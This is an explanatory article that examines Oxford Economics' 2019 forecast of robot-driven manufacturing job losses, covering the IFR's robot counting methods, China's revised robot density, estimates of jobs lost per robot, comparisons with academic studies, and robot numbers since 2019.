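# How Oxford Economics forecast job losses to robots and ranked regions by vulnerability

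## The 2019 report and the robot counts behind it

*How Robots Change the World*, published on 26 June 2019 by the forecasting and consulting firm Oxford Economics, examines how industrial robots affect manufacturing jobs and which places lose most. An industrial robot is a programmable machine arm that welds, paints, assembles or moves things in a factory. The report's web page lists James Lambert, who directs the firm's economic consulting in Asia, and Edward Cone, its editorial director for thought leadership, as team members. Lambert (2024), in *AI and robots in 2025*, adds a co-author, Richard Holt, an expert on city economies, and describes a collaboration between the firm's technology practice, economic impact analysts, macroeconomic forecasters and city specialists. The study was intended mainly for policymakers. Dent-Spargo (2019), in *Automation and inequality*, describes its aim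 as helping them build an early warning system for the risks of automation.

In 2019, Oxford Economics forecast that robots would take up to 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. Separately, it said the number of robots in use might also reach 20 million, 14 million of them in China. It estimated that robots had taken about 1.7 million manufacturing jobs since 2000, of which Prolific London listed 550,000 in China, 400,000 in Europe and 260,000 in the United States. Each new robot displaced 1.6 manufacturing workers on average, and more in poorer regions. These losses cover only manufacturing jobs. In the excerpts that make up Asian Robotics Review's *Three Trends in Global Robotics*, Oxford Economics expected robots to raise productivity and to create jobs about as fast as they destroyed them.

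Oxford Economics started with robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Its economists estimated how many manufacturing jobs one additional robot removes, then projected the number of robots to 2030 to calculate total job losses. They also produced the Robot Vulnerability Index, which, according to Logistics Manager's *Robot rate of adoption accelerates*, ranks the regions of seven developed economies by how susceptible their workforces are to new robots. The estimate, the projection and the index all depend on the IFR's counts.

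### What the IFR counts

Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, gives the current rules for what counts as an industrial robot, which differ only in detail from those of 2019. The definition follows a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. The machine must be an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, fixed or mobile, and meant for industrial automation. An arm that a person steers with a joystick does not count, because it is not automatically controlled. "Reprogrammable" means that someone can change the arm's motions without altering its hardware. "Multipurpose" means that the arm can be adapted to a different application, with physical changes if necessary. Conveyors, elevators and knitting machines do not count.

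The IFR also generally leaves out "dedicated" robots, which are built for one particular machine and controlled by it, though some look much like the robots it counts. Examples are loaders for machine tools, equipment that assembles circuit boards, and automated storage and retrieval systems. A retrieval system may eliminate as many jobs as a row of welding arms without adding to the total. The IFR does count the arms that move silicon wafers in chip plants, because they have their own control systems. It classes a wheeled robot that carries parts around a factory as a service robot, but if the owner mounts an arm on it, the arm counts as an industrial robot. A robot bartender also counts, because its arm is of an industrial type.

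The robot counts record installations, meaning new robots put to work in a given year. Almost all the world's suppliers report their figures annually to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, describe two questionnaires, one covering installations by country and application (welding, painting and so on) and the other by country and customer industry. The IFR checks that the two give the same national totals. National robot associations also supply figures, which the IFR uses to check the suppliers' reports and to fill in for companies that did not report. Many suppliers know only when and where they shipped a robot, so the IFR accepts shipments in place of installations. As a result, a robot is counted in the wrong year if it sits in a warehouse over the new year, or in the wrong country if a reseller exports it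 without telling its maker.

### From installations to a stock

Nobody goes round the world's factories counting the robots still at work. For every country except Japan, whose robot association reports its own figure, the IFR estimates the operational stock by assuming that each robot works for exactly 12 years and then disappears. If *I* stands for the installations of a year and *R* for the stock at its end, then

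*R*(t) = *I*(t) + *I*(t−1) + … + *I*(t−11).

The foreword to the same yearbook, Müller's *World Robotics 2025*, gives 542,076 installations in 2024 and a stock of 4,663,773, up 8.9 percent on the year. The stock therefore grew by about 380,000, so the roughly 160,000 robots installed in 2012 must have dropped out of the count under the rule, whether or not they were still in use.

The 12-year service life is a convention with little evidence behind it. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average might be nearer 15 years, while German and American tax rules write robots off over five or six, which Müller thinks is too short. Cheap recent models may last less than five years. Assuming a 15-year life would add the robots installed in 2010, 2011 and 2012 to the stock for 2024, and the 2012 robots alone would raise it by more than 3 percent. That error is tolerable in a total but more of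 a problem in a statistical estimate that relies on yearly changes in the stock, because a burst of buying is counted as a burst of scrapping 12 years later, whether or not the robots were scrapped.

Economists usually prefer to depreciate capital a little each year. Jurkat and colleagues calculated the annual depreciation rate that the IFR's rule implies for the world robot stock. It averaged about 7 percent between 1993 and 2019, ranging from 4.6 to 9.8 percent in individual years. When they recalculated the stock using constant rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent, the 5 percent rate came closest to the IFR's series. The depreciation assumption affects the year-to-year changes in the series more than its long-term growth.

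Robot density is the stock of robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. It lets a reader compare a large country with a small one. Calculating it also requires employment statistics, which the IFR does not collect itself.

### Where the 2019 report started

Oxford Economics put the world stock at 2.25 million robots, three times the number two decades earlier. Tech Brew's *Here's a Comprehensive Report on the Robotization of Our World* (2019) gives the base year as 1999. Tripling in 20 years takes average growth of a little under 6 percent a year. But the stock had more than doubled since 2010, which takes at least 8 percent a year, so it had grown no more than 1.5-fold in the decade before. The case for a steep forecast started from this acceleration.

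The early part of that comparison is unreliable because, as Jurkat and colleagues point out, the Japanese figures until 2000 included dedicated machines that the international definition excludes. Those machines stayed in Japan's stock until they aged out. The 1999 baseline is therefore too high, and the like-for-like rise was probably more than threefold.

China had about a fifth of the robots in use and was installing one in every three new ones, according to Manufacturing Automation's *Industrial robots may displace 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030*. Its share of the robots in use was smaller because that count covers 12 years of installations, and China had only recently begun to buy robots in quantity. As it kept buying, its share rose. China had 43.5 percent of the world's robots by the end of 2024, and the world total had reached 5 million a year later, according to IFR's *Five Million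 Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

### What the counts leave out

The database counts every robot equally, whether it lifts car bodies or packs biscuits on a tabletop, and whether it dates from 1993 or 2019. Jurkat and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the whole database. They note that many recent robots are smaller and cheaper, and that the arm makes up only about a third of the cost of a working system, with the rest going to computers, software and other equipment. Equal counting is also a problem for a forecast based on jobs lost per robot, because the forecaster applies an estimate from robots already at work to robots that nobody has built yet. Smaller robots might each displace fewer people and cleverer ones more, and a count of robots can't show which effect will be larger.

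The forecast of 20 million lost jobs covers only industrial robots in manufacturing, and the counts behind it leave out some of those. The IFR counts robots sold on the open market, so it misses the ones manufacturers build for their own plants. It reports service robots in a separate yearbook, and neither set of figures includes software, even when it replaces clerks. Lambert acknowledged in 2024 that the firm's quantitative analysis had dealt with hardware and industrial uses.

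The IFR reports robot counts for 76 geographic units, the smallest of which is normally a country, so no figure exists for Cumbria or Michigan. Anyone who wants one has to divide up the national total using some other measure, such as each region's mix of industries, and the industry figures are incomplete too. On average over 1993 to 2019, Jurkat and colleagues could not assign 45 percent of a country's robot stock to any industry. Small markets account for much of that, and the share has fallen sharply since 2005, but in Western and Northern Europe it still averaged 28 percent. To protect confidentiality, the IFR publishes a figure only if at least four companies contributed to it. Otherwise it moves the robots to an "unspecified" class and reports zero in their original category. Before 2011, the figures for the United States also included Canada and Mexico, which affects more than half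 of the period over which Oxford Economics measured past job losses.

### China's shrinking density

The IFR's most striking error was in its employment data. In November 2024, IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* reported that China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023. The federation's president, Takayuki Ito, marvelled that China had achieved this despite "a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people". The yearbook for 2024 raised the density to 567. On 8 April 2026, IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* gave 166 for that same year, and China dropped from third place in the world to twenty-second.

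The number of robots had not fallen. The federation says only that the new figure uses updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. It does not name the series, but dividing the robot stock by each density shows how much the number of workers changed.

| 2024 | Robots in use | Density, old | Workers implied | Density, revised | Workers implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
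| China | 2.03 million | 567 | 36 million | 166 | 122 million |
| World | 4.66 million | 177 | 263 million | 132 | 353 million |

In the statistics, the Chinese workforce grew by about 86 million and the world's by about 90 million, so China also accounts for nearly all of the fall in the global average.

The Substack post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by ameliakmichael, identified the fault before the IFR corrected it. Dividing the 2023 robot stock by the published density gave 37 million workers, close to the 35.8 million manufacturing employees that China's statistical yearbook listed in "urban non-private units". That category is left over from the planned economy and omits private companies, which now employ most Chinese factory workers. The 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Using the 105 million gives a density of 167 for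 2023.

An update to the post notes that this is close to the IFR's 166. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two figures are for different years. The IFR reports that China's density rose 17 percent in 2024, which puts its revised figure for 2023 at about 142. The new density also implies 122 million workers, which is much closer to the census total with the self-employed (123 million) than without them. The IFR's earlier count of workers seems to have been far too narrow, and its new one is, if anything, too broad.

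The change in how density is calculated doesn't affect the robot counts behind the 2019 forecast, or the broad trend. China's density grew by 21 percent in 2024 on the old basis and by 17 percent on the new. Lambert's observation in 2024 that density had surged in China still holds, though the old density figures do not. Oxford Economics also relied on such figures. Its report compared China's 68 robots per 10,000 workers with 303 in Japan and 631 in South Korea, and took the gap as a sign of how far China still had to go. If the IFR was already leaving out workers at private firms at that time, the gap was wider than the report showed.

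The report also predicted that if investment continued on its current path, China would have close to eight million robots by 2030, as its density approached the European Union's average. Those two predictions are hard to reconcile. Eight million robots would be about 650 per 10,000 workers in a workforce of 122 million, or more than 2,000 in a workforce of 37 million, while the EU average in 2024 was 231.

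## How jobs lost per robot were estimated, and how other studies compare

Oxford Economics estimated that since 2004 each additional industrial robot had displaced 1.3 manufacturing workers in its first year and 1.6 in the longer run. The 1.6 is a total that already includes the 1.3. Dent-Spargo puts the delay down to the time companies need to get to grips with new machines, which holds back the productivity gains. Supply Chain Dive likewise explains that firms gradually work out how best to deploy their robots. (Oxford Economics also gives 1.3 as the loss per robot in higher-income regions, which is a separate estimate.)

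"Displaced" jobs are those that the same factories would have had without the robot but do not have with it. If a plant of 100 people would have grown to 110 but grows only to 108 because it bought a robot, the robot has displaced two jobs, even though the owner dismissed nobody. Economists cannot observe how many people the plant would have employed without the robot, so they infer the missing jobs by comparing places or industries that bought many robots with others that bought few.

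### What Oxford Economics made public

The firm made this comparison with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other quantities constant. Its public summaries give only an outline. Prolific London refers to an econometric study of "major economies", and the abstract of the *2019/20 Rybczynski Prize Essay*, in which the team presented the work to fellow economists, mentions "a range of advanced economies". *Where the Robots Will Land*, a news item on the report, says the firm compared the IFR's robot data with statistics on employment, wages and GDP.

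None of these accounts lists the countries or gives the last year of data. They also don't specify whether each observation in the regression was a country, an industry or a region, or which other influences on employment the firm controlled for. They give no margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether 1.6 is distinguishable from 1.3 or from 2. The estimate may start when it does because the IFR's American figures have no industry breakdown before 2004, but the summaries don't confirm this.

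The most important gap concerns reverse causation. Robots affect employment, but the state of an industry also affects how many robots it buys. A regression that doesn't account for this can estimate an effect of the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

### Why a raw correlation misleads

Strong demand can lead a carmaker to build a new line, fill it with robots and hire people to run it. Comparing robots with jobs at that firm would wrongly suggest that the robots created the work. A struggling manufacturer may automate to cut costs and shed workers it would have lost anyway, so the same comparison would overstate the number of jobs lost to robots.

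The IFR has used a comparison of this kind to rebut research that had found job losses. In a statement that The Robot Report quotes, it noted that the world's robot stock rose by about 65 percent between 2013 and 2018 while employment in the American car industry rose by 22 percent, from 824,400 to 1,005,000. But American carmakers were still recovering from the financial crisis in 2013, and the figures don't show how many people they would have hired with fewer robots.

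The number of robots can move with employment for reasons other than the robots' effect on jobs. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give two examples from the United States. Union pressure for higher wages might lead carmakers both to buy robots and to employ fewer people. A recession in Detroit might change local firms' plans for robots as well as their payrolls.

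### Shift-share exposure and instruments

The usual remedy starts by replacing a region's actual robot purchases with an estimate of its exposure. Economists call the measure "shift-share" because it combines industry-wide shifts with local shares. For a region *r* and industries *i*,

exposure(*r*) = Σ*ᵢ* [*L*(*r*,*i*) / *L*(*r*)] × [Δ*R*(*i*) / *L*(*i*)]

*L*(*r*,*i*) is the number of people in the region who worked in industry *i* at the start of the period, and *L*(*r*) is the region's whole workforce. Δ*R*(*i*) is the number of robots the industry added nationally, and *L*(*i*) is its national workforce in thousands. The result is in robots per thousand workers.

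Suppose a country's car industry employs 500,000 people and adds 5,000 robots, or 10 per thousand workers. Its food industry employs a million and adds 1,000 robots, or 1 per thousand. No other industry adds any. A region with 20 percent of its workers in cars and 10 percent in food has an exposure of 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.1. A region with 2 percent in cars and 20 percent in food has an exposure of 0.02 × 10 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.4. An economist then tests whether employment fell more in the car region than in the food region, relative to each region's size. This measure doesn't require regional robot counts, which are not available.

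Exposure does not by itself remove reverse causation, because the national car industry may have bought robots in response to its own troubles. Economists address this with an instrument, a variable that is related to robot adoption and should affect local employment only through it. Acemoglu and Restrepo combined American regions' employment shares from 1970 with the robots that the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all ahead of the United States in robotics. A slump in Detroit is unlikely to make Italian carmakers buy robots. They more likely buy them because robots have improved, and American carmakers can buy the improved robots too. The regression uses only the part of American exposure that the European figures predict.

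The method fails if something else hits the same industries in both Europe and the United States. Chinese competition, for example, could shrink furniture making in Italy and North Carolina and push manufacturers in both places to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo say the strategy is no panacea, but they controlled for Chinese imports and checked that the most exposed areas were not already following a different trend between 1970 and 1990.

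Using an instrument can change the estimated effect of robots considerably. Antón, Klenert and colleagues (2020), in *The labour market impact of robotisation in Europe*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran the regression for 129 European regions with and without South Korean robot adoption as an instrument. For 1995 to 2005, the estimated effect on industrial employment was small, positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero without the instrument, but negative and significant with it.

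Oxford Economics mentions neither instruments nor exposure in its public summaries, so it is unclear whether it used an instrument. It published separate results for richer and poorer regions, so it must have had some way of assigning robots to regions, and employment shares are the usual tool for that. If the firm ran a plain regression, its estimate of 1.6 jobs lost per robot would be too low if growing manufacturers bought most of the robots, and too high if declining ones did.

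### Checking the 1.7 million lost jobs

Oxford Economics appears from the arithmetic to have calculated its figure of 1.7 million manufacturing jobs lost to robots since 2000 by multiplying the estimate of 1.6 jobs lost per robot by the growth in the robot stock, rather than by counting actual losses.

Dividing 1.7 million lost jobs by 1.6 jobs per robot gives about 1.06 million added robots. The world had roughly 750,000 robots at the start of the period (a third of 2.25 million), so it would need about 1.8 million at the end. Supply Chain Dive dates the Chinese losses to 2016. The IFR's 65 percent rise to 2.4 million between 2013 and 2018 implies about 1.45 million robots in 2013 and, with steady growth, 1.8 million during 2016, so the job-loss total is consistent with the robot counts.

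AIwire's *Robots Take Aim at Low Wage Workers, 20M Job Losses by 2030* (2019) quotes Oxford Economics as writing that "each newly installed robot" displaces 1.6 workers. But under the IFR's 12-year rule, the 1.8 million robots in use at the end of 2016 were all those installed from 2005 to 2016, and multiplying that number by 1.6 would give 2.9 million lost jobs. To arrive at 1.7 million, the firm must have counted only net additions to the stock, leaving out robots that replaced worn-out ones and so displaced nobody.

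The regional figures fit less exactly. According to Dent-Spargo, the United States and Europe together had added 370,000 robots since 2000. At 1.6 jobs lost per robot, that implies 592,000 lost jobs, but Oxford Economics reported 660,000 (400,000 in Europe and 260,000 in the United States), or nearly 1.8 per robot. China's 550,000 lost jobs imply 344,000 robots, close to a fifth of the world stock in 2016 and in line with the share that the firm gave. Japan's stock fell by 100,000 robots, so the same rate would imply a gain of 160,000 manufacturing jobs. It is unclear from the summaries whether the world total includes that gain.

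The 1.7 million figure was calculated from the estimate, so it can't serve as evidence for the estimate. The calculation also applies the estimate outside the data it was based on, to the years before 2004 and, if the sample consisted of advanced economies as the prize essay's abstract suggests, to China. The extension to China matters more because China accounts for about a third of the losses.

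Findings are mixed on whether robots displace more people in poorer countries. Kapetaniou and Pissarides, in *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment*, studied 13 countries and found that those with weak capabilities for innovation substituted robots for workers much more than the others. Antón and colleagues cite work by Carbonero, Ernst and Weber that found job losses particularly in developing countries. But *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) cites a study by de Vries and co-authors that linked robots to a declining share of routine manual jobs in high-income countries and found no such link in emerging ones.

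The losses were small relative to the workforce. RealClearPolicy's *Automation, Jobs and Productivity* (2019) puts them at 2 percent of manufacturing workers in the United States and 1 percent in China. The Chinese share implies a manufacturing workforce of about 55 million. The same losses would be about half a percent of the 105 million manufacturing employees in China's 2023 census.

### Manufacturing jobs, all jobs and hours

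Oxford Economics' estimate of 1.6 jobs lost per robot covers only manufacturing, while most academic studies estimate a robot's effect on all employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot. Some of those jobs were outside factories, because laid-off workers spend less and so construction, shops and personal services shrink.

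The loss was smaller for the country as a whole. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot. If 60 percent of people work, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.2 points is two jobs per thousand people, and two divided by 0.6 is 3.3.

The national estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot is lower than the local estimate of six because robots also benefit people outside the zone where they are installed. A robot in Michigan makes cars cheaper in Arizona and raises profits for shareholders everywhere. Comparing zones can't measure gains that all of them share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated those gains from a model of trade between zones. The national figure therefore depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

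Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot covers jobs of all kinds, while Oxford Economics' estimate of 1.6 covers only manufacturing. The two would agree if about half of the American losses fell outside manufacturing. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found the effects to be most pronounced in manufacturing, which suggests that their estimate for that sector alone would be higher than 1.6. Their main estimates also stop in 2007, only three years into Oxford Economics' period.

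Studies with similar designs in other countries give a wide range of estimates. Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018) found that one more robot per thousand workers cut the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points in six countries with 85.5 percent of the European Union's industrial robots. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Automation or Globalization?*, found a drop of 0.5 percentage points for the same increase in robots across 352 British cities. The same rough conversion gives about three jobs lost per robot in the six countries and eight in Britain. Both are local effects, so they should be compared with the local American estimate of six.

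In Germany, the estimated effect of robots depends on which jobs are counted. Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that robots reduced manufacturing employment there, and a 2017 version of their study put the loss at about two factory jobs per robot, the closest match to Oxford Economics' estimate. Yet total employment did not fall, because services added as many jobs as factories lost. *Robots and reshoring*, a comparison of European countries, also reports that robots generally reduced manufacturing employment, but total employment fell significantly only in Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom. It showed no significant change in Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland or Spain.

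Oxford Economics also used the job histories of more than 35,000 people to study where American factory workers had gone. Prolific London reports that over half of those who left production work in the previous two decades moved into transport, construction and maintenance, or office work. Those jobs look less secure given Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that construction was among the sectors that lost jobs in the areas most exposed to robots.

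In Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (2015), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels describe how they compared 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots raised productivity and wages and had no significant effect on total hours worked, though low- and middle-skilled workers may have lost out. Total hours can hold steady while jobs disappear if the remaining employees work longer. Comparing industries also misses the losses to shops and builders when a factory lays off their customers, which a regional study includes.

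| Study | Place and period | Outcome | Effect of more robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics | "Major economies", from 2004 | Manufacturing jobs | 1.6 fewer per robot |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | United States, 1990–2007 | All jobs | About 6 fewer per robot locally, 3.3 nationally |
| Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Hours worked | No significant change |
| Dauth and co-authors | Germany, 1994–2014 | Manufacturing jobs and all jobs | Factory losses, offset by services |
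| Antón and colleagues | European regions, 1995–2005 | Industrial employment rate | Small fall |
| Antón and colleagues | European regions, 2005–2015 | Industrial employment rate | Rise or no effect |

Studies of individual firms report the most favourable effects of robots on employment. Antón and colleagues cite several in which companies that automated later employed more people. But a firm that buys robots may grow by taking customers from rivals that did not, and the jobs those rivals lose do not appear in its employment figures. Another study they cite found that the overall effect on employment in France was negative.

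### Where the studies disagree

According to Virgillito's critical review of research on technology and employment, the conflicting findings also stem from differences in method and in what studies count as technology. In a 2025 conference paper, Cette, Spiezia and Nobile still described the employment effects of robots as "a matter of vivid debate".

The findings differ most sharply for Europe after 2005. Antón and colleagues roughly reproduced the negative correlation between robots and employment that Chiacchio and colleagues had found in six countries over the decade to 2005. In the same countries over the following decade, the correlation was positive. Neither the choice of countries nor a switch from factory jobs to all jobs can explain the change, because the countries were the same and the main outcome in both decades was employment in industry (manufacturing, mining, utilities and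 construction).

The positive result is uncertain. South Korean adoption, the instrument, predicted European adoption well in the first decade but poorly in the second, when the financial crisis hit countries unevenly and some industries' robot stocks shrank. A weak instrument gives unreliable estimates. The estimate also changed with the method of measurement. When Antón and colleagues treated the two decades as separate observations, the instrumented effect was positive, but when they measured a single change from 1995 to 2015, it was slightly negative. The two calculations covered different sets of regions, however. They concluded that the effect had been small and that even its sign depended on the specification.

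Other studies also cast doubt on a steady loss of factory jobs. Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Antón compared industries in different countries and found that robots often had a positive effect on employment when the analysis covered only manufacturing and the data extended to 2015. *Robotisation, employment and industrial growth intertwined across global value chains* followed industries around the world from 2000 to 2014 and found that new robots had no significant overall effect on industrial employment growth.

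Oxford Economics' estimate of 1.6 jobs lost per robot starts in 2004, so it covers much the same years in which the Joint Research Centre found no loss of industrial jobs in Europe. The two findings could both be right if losses outside Europe were large enough, but Oxford Economics attributed the loss of 400,000 jobs in Europe to robots.

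## The forecast for 2030 and how it compares with robot numbers since

With an estimate of 1.6 jobs lost per robot in hand, Oxford Economics needed only a projection of robot numbers to forecast job losses:

jobs lost by 2030 = 1.6 × (robots in 2030 − robots in 2019)

This formula isn't in the firm's public summaries, but it reproduces the firm's figure of 1.7 million past losses and, as shown below, most of its figures for 2030. The 2030 forecast counts only robots added after 2019, because the effects of the 2.25 million already at work are past. Supply Chain Digest's *Oxford Economics Says Robots Benefits will Outweigh Cons* (2019) accordingly describes the 20 million jobs as "additional" losses.

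Fast Company points out that robots would take more than 11 times as many factory jobs in ten years as they had in the previous twenty. The whole increase comes from the projected number of robots, because the forecast uses the same rate of 1.6 workers displaced per robot, whether the robot is installed in 2005 or 2029. Losing 20 million jobs at that rate takes 12.5 million extra robots, about 12 times the number behind the past losses. The calculation doesn't account for robots becoming more sophisticated, although AIwire reads the jump as a sign of how capable they are becoming. Adrian Cooper, the firm's chief executive, also wrote in the foreword that robots would displace workers "at an increasing rate" as they grew more sophisticated.

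Oxford Economics gave three reasons to expect so many: falling prices, better robots and growing demand for manufactured goods, above all in China. Prices fell more slowly than the firm's word "plummeting" suggests. According to Supply Chain Digest, the average robot became 11 percent cheaper between 2011 and 2016, or a little over 2 percent a year. Wages probably mattered more, since unit labour costs in Chinese manufacturing had risen by over 65 percent since 2008. Robots were also spreading beyond car plants, with high-tech manufacturers taking 31 percent of new ones in 2016, up from 21 percent in 2000. These trends support a forecast of growth but don't determine its rate, and the public summaries don't explain how the firm chose one.

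### Two headlines of 20 million

On its report page, Oxford Economics gave headline figures of 20 million robots and 20 million lost jobs without linking either to a scenario. The two figures can't belong to the same forecast if each added robot displaces 1.6 jobs, though a reader would naturally assume they do. A stock of 20 million robots would mean 17.75 million added robots and about 28 million lost jobs. A loss of 20 million jobs would mean a stock of just under 15 million robots.

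The mismatch is clearer in China, where the firm projected close to 8 million robots if investment kept growing "at its current trajectory" and, in a second projection, as many as 14 million. China started with 450,000 robots, about a fifth of the world's total. Reaching 8 million would add 7.55 million robots and eliminate 12.1 million jobs, which is consistent with the forecast of about 12 million Chinese losses that AIwire reports. (The Recycler's *China robots* (2019) gives "over 11 million", which fits if "close to" 8 million means slightly less.) Reaching 14 million would eliminate 21.7 million jobs in China alone, more than the published total for the world.

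Oxford Economics may have assumed that later robots displace fewer people. Dividing 12 million lost jobs by the 13.55 million robots in the higher projection gives 0.9 jobs per robot, below the lowest average the firm published, 1.3.

The most likely explanation is that the jobs headline comes from the current-trajectory scenario and the robots headline from one with faster investment. RealClearPolicy offers some support for this. It reports that as many as 30 million jobs could disappear "under the high-investment scenario", close to the 28 million that the formula gives. But the article is not very reliable. It describes China's 14 million out of 20 million robots as "20 percent of the global total", and also gives nearly 14 million as the number of Chinese workers displaced. The firm's own wording doesn't clearly separate the scenarios either. Supply Chain Digest quotes a passage in which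 China reaches 14 million if "this trajectory of investment continues", almost the same condition that elsewhere leads to 8 million. The split into two scenarios is therefore inferred from the arithmetic, and the firm's summaries don't confirm it.

If the inference is right, the scenarios differ almost entirely in China. The Recycler lists the forecast job losses elsewhere as almost 2 million in the European Union, almost 1.7 million in the United States, almost 800,000 in South Korea and 3 million in the rest of the world. These losses total 7.5 million, which corresponds to 4.7 million robots on top of the 1.8 million already there. That makes about 6.5 million robots outside China, compared with 6 million in the robots headline.

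China also accounts for about three-fifths of the forecast job losses, up from a third of past losses. But Fast Company reports that the figure of 1.6 jobs lost per robot is an average for the world's 29 most advanced economies.

### What the 8.5 percent means

Oxford Economics also expressed the 20 million as 8.5 percent of manufacturing employment. South China Morning Post's *Robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030* reports that the sector would be 8.5 percent smaller in 2030 than it would be that year "if robots were not remaking the market". Prolific London leaves out this baseline and reports a global manufacturing workforce "8.5% smaller by 2030", which sounds like a fall from the 2019 level.

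Dividing 20 million by 0.085 puts that workforce at about 235 million, or 215 million after the losses. If the world had 210 million factory workers in 2019, it could gain 5 million by 2030 and the forecast would still be exactly right, because without robots it would have gained 25 million. Payroll counts therefore can't confirm or refute a forecast of this kind. Later data can test only one part of it directly, the number of robots.

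The percentage also depends on the number of factory workers. The IFR's revised densities imply that there are 353 million, and the same 20 million jobs would be less than 6 percent of that.

### The robotics dividend

The firm also estimated what robots add to output. It found that a 1 percent rise in robots per manufacturing worker raised output per worker across the whole economy by 0.1 percent. It then simulated faster robot adoption in its Global Economic Model, which represents how national economies affect one another. With robot installations 30 percent above the baseline forecast, world GDP in 2030 was 5.3 percent, or $4.9 trillion, higher. Asian Robotics Review reprints the firm's name for this gain, "the $5 trillion robotics dividend". The sum includes only the gain from installing more robots than the firm expected.

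The estimated response of output supplies only about half of the 5.3 percent. If 1 percent more robots raises output per worker by 0.1 percent, then 30 percent more raises it by

1.3^0.1 − 1 ≈ 2.7 percent.

Even that result assumes a robot stock 30 percent larger than baseline. Under the IFR's 12-year rule, the stock at the end of 2030 consists of robots installed from 2019 on, so it would be that large only if installations ran 30 percent above baseline in every one of those years. If installations rose to that level gradually, the stock would be less than 30 percent larger. The extra robots would also displace workers, which raises the number of robots per remaining worker, but accounting for this lifts the result only to about 3 percent.

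The rest must come from the model's other equations, and the firm's summaries don't break it down. Some may come from investment. When workers produce more, new buildings and machines earn more, so companies add them. In a textbook growth model where capital receives a third of income, this eventually turns a productivity gain of 2.7 percent into about 4 percent more output. Cheaper goods may also contribute by leaving consumers with more to spend. But adding these effects risks counting some of them twice, because the 0.1 percent came from real economies, where some of that investment and spending had presumably already followed the robots.

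It is also doubtful whether the relationship, which was estimated from much smaller robot stocks, holds for an increase from 2.25 million robots to nearly 15 million. For this more than sixfold rise, the same formula implies that industrial robots alone would raise output per worker worldwide by about 21 percent.

### Whether new jobs make up for the losses

Oxford Economics called fears of permanent job destruction "somewhat exaggerated". According to Supply Chain Digest, the firm argued that robots make goods cheaper, so people can buy more with their wages, and the extra spending creates jobs elsewhere in the economy. But in a passage that The Recycler reproduces, the firm judged that new manufacturing jobs were unlikely to equal the number displaced.

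The firm sometimes weighed job losses against the value robots create instead of the jobs they create. Fox Business' *Robots could take 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030, report claims* quotes it as writing that this value "more than offsets" robots' disruptive impact on employment. Value can exceed losses while employment falls, if the gains go to shareholders and to consumers who already have work. The firm claimed only that robots create jobs at a rate "comparable" to that at which they destroy them. Its summaries give no number of jobs created to compare with the 20 million it forecast would be lost.

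Two years later, in *Don’t fear the robots—but do prepare for them* (2021), Oxford Economics acknowledged that its optimistic baseline projections "assume" a positive effect on employment. Its evidence was that technology had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. The firm also used its Global Economic Model to simulate an alternative in which robots spread through services as they had through manufacturing, taking on work in retail, customer service and healthcare. Output still rose, but real wages fell and a smaller share of income went to workers. The firm considered this outcome unlikely because it broke with precedent, but conceded that nobody could rule it out entirely.

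In 2019, Oxford Economics judged the fields that had taken in most former American factory workers, such as transport and office work, to be "among the most vulnerable to automation over the next decade", as quoted by RealClearPolicy. Factory workers who lose their jobs to robots may therefore find it harder to move into other work than they did in the past. Research on past robots is also mixed, finding that service jobs made up for the factory losses in Germany but that the United States had a net loss of jobs.

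So the offset is plausible, and Germany shows that it can happen, but the firm comes closer to assuming it than to demonstrating it.

### Robot numbers since 2019

IFR figures from September 2026 put the world stock at 5 million robots at the end of 2025, up 9 percent in a year. If it keeps growing at 9 percent, the stock at the end of 2030 will be

5.0 × 1.09⁵ ≈ 7.7 million.

That is 5.45 million more robots than Oxford Economics started from. At 1.6 jobs lost per robot, the increase would eliminate 8.7 million jobs, less than half the number forecast. About half of those losses would already have happened by the end of 2025.

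| Path to 2030 | Robots in 2030 | Jobs lost at 1.6 per robot | Yearly growth needed from end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at the 2025 rate | 7.7 million | 8.7 million | 9 percent |
| Jobs headline, worked backwards | Just under 15 million | 20 million | 24 percent |
| Robots headline | 20 million | 28 million | 32 percent |

The IFR's outlook implies a slightly lower number than simple extrapolation. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations grow at a steady rate between those years and through 2030, factories will add about 3.8 million robots by the end of 2030. Over the same period, robots installed from 2014 to 2018 will drop out of the count. Factories installed 254,000 in 2015 and roughly 380,000 in 2017, so the total for those five years is perhaps 1.6 million. That leaves a stock of about 7.2 million.

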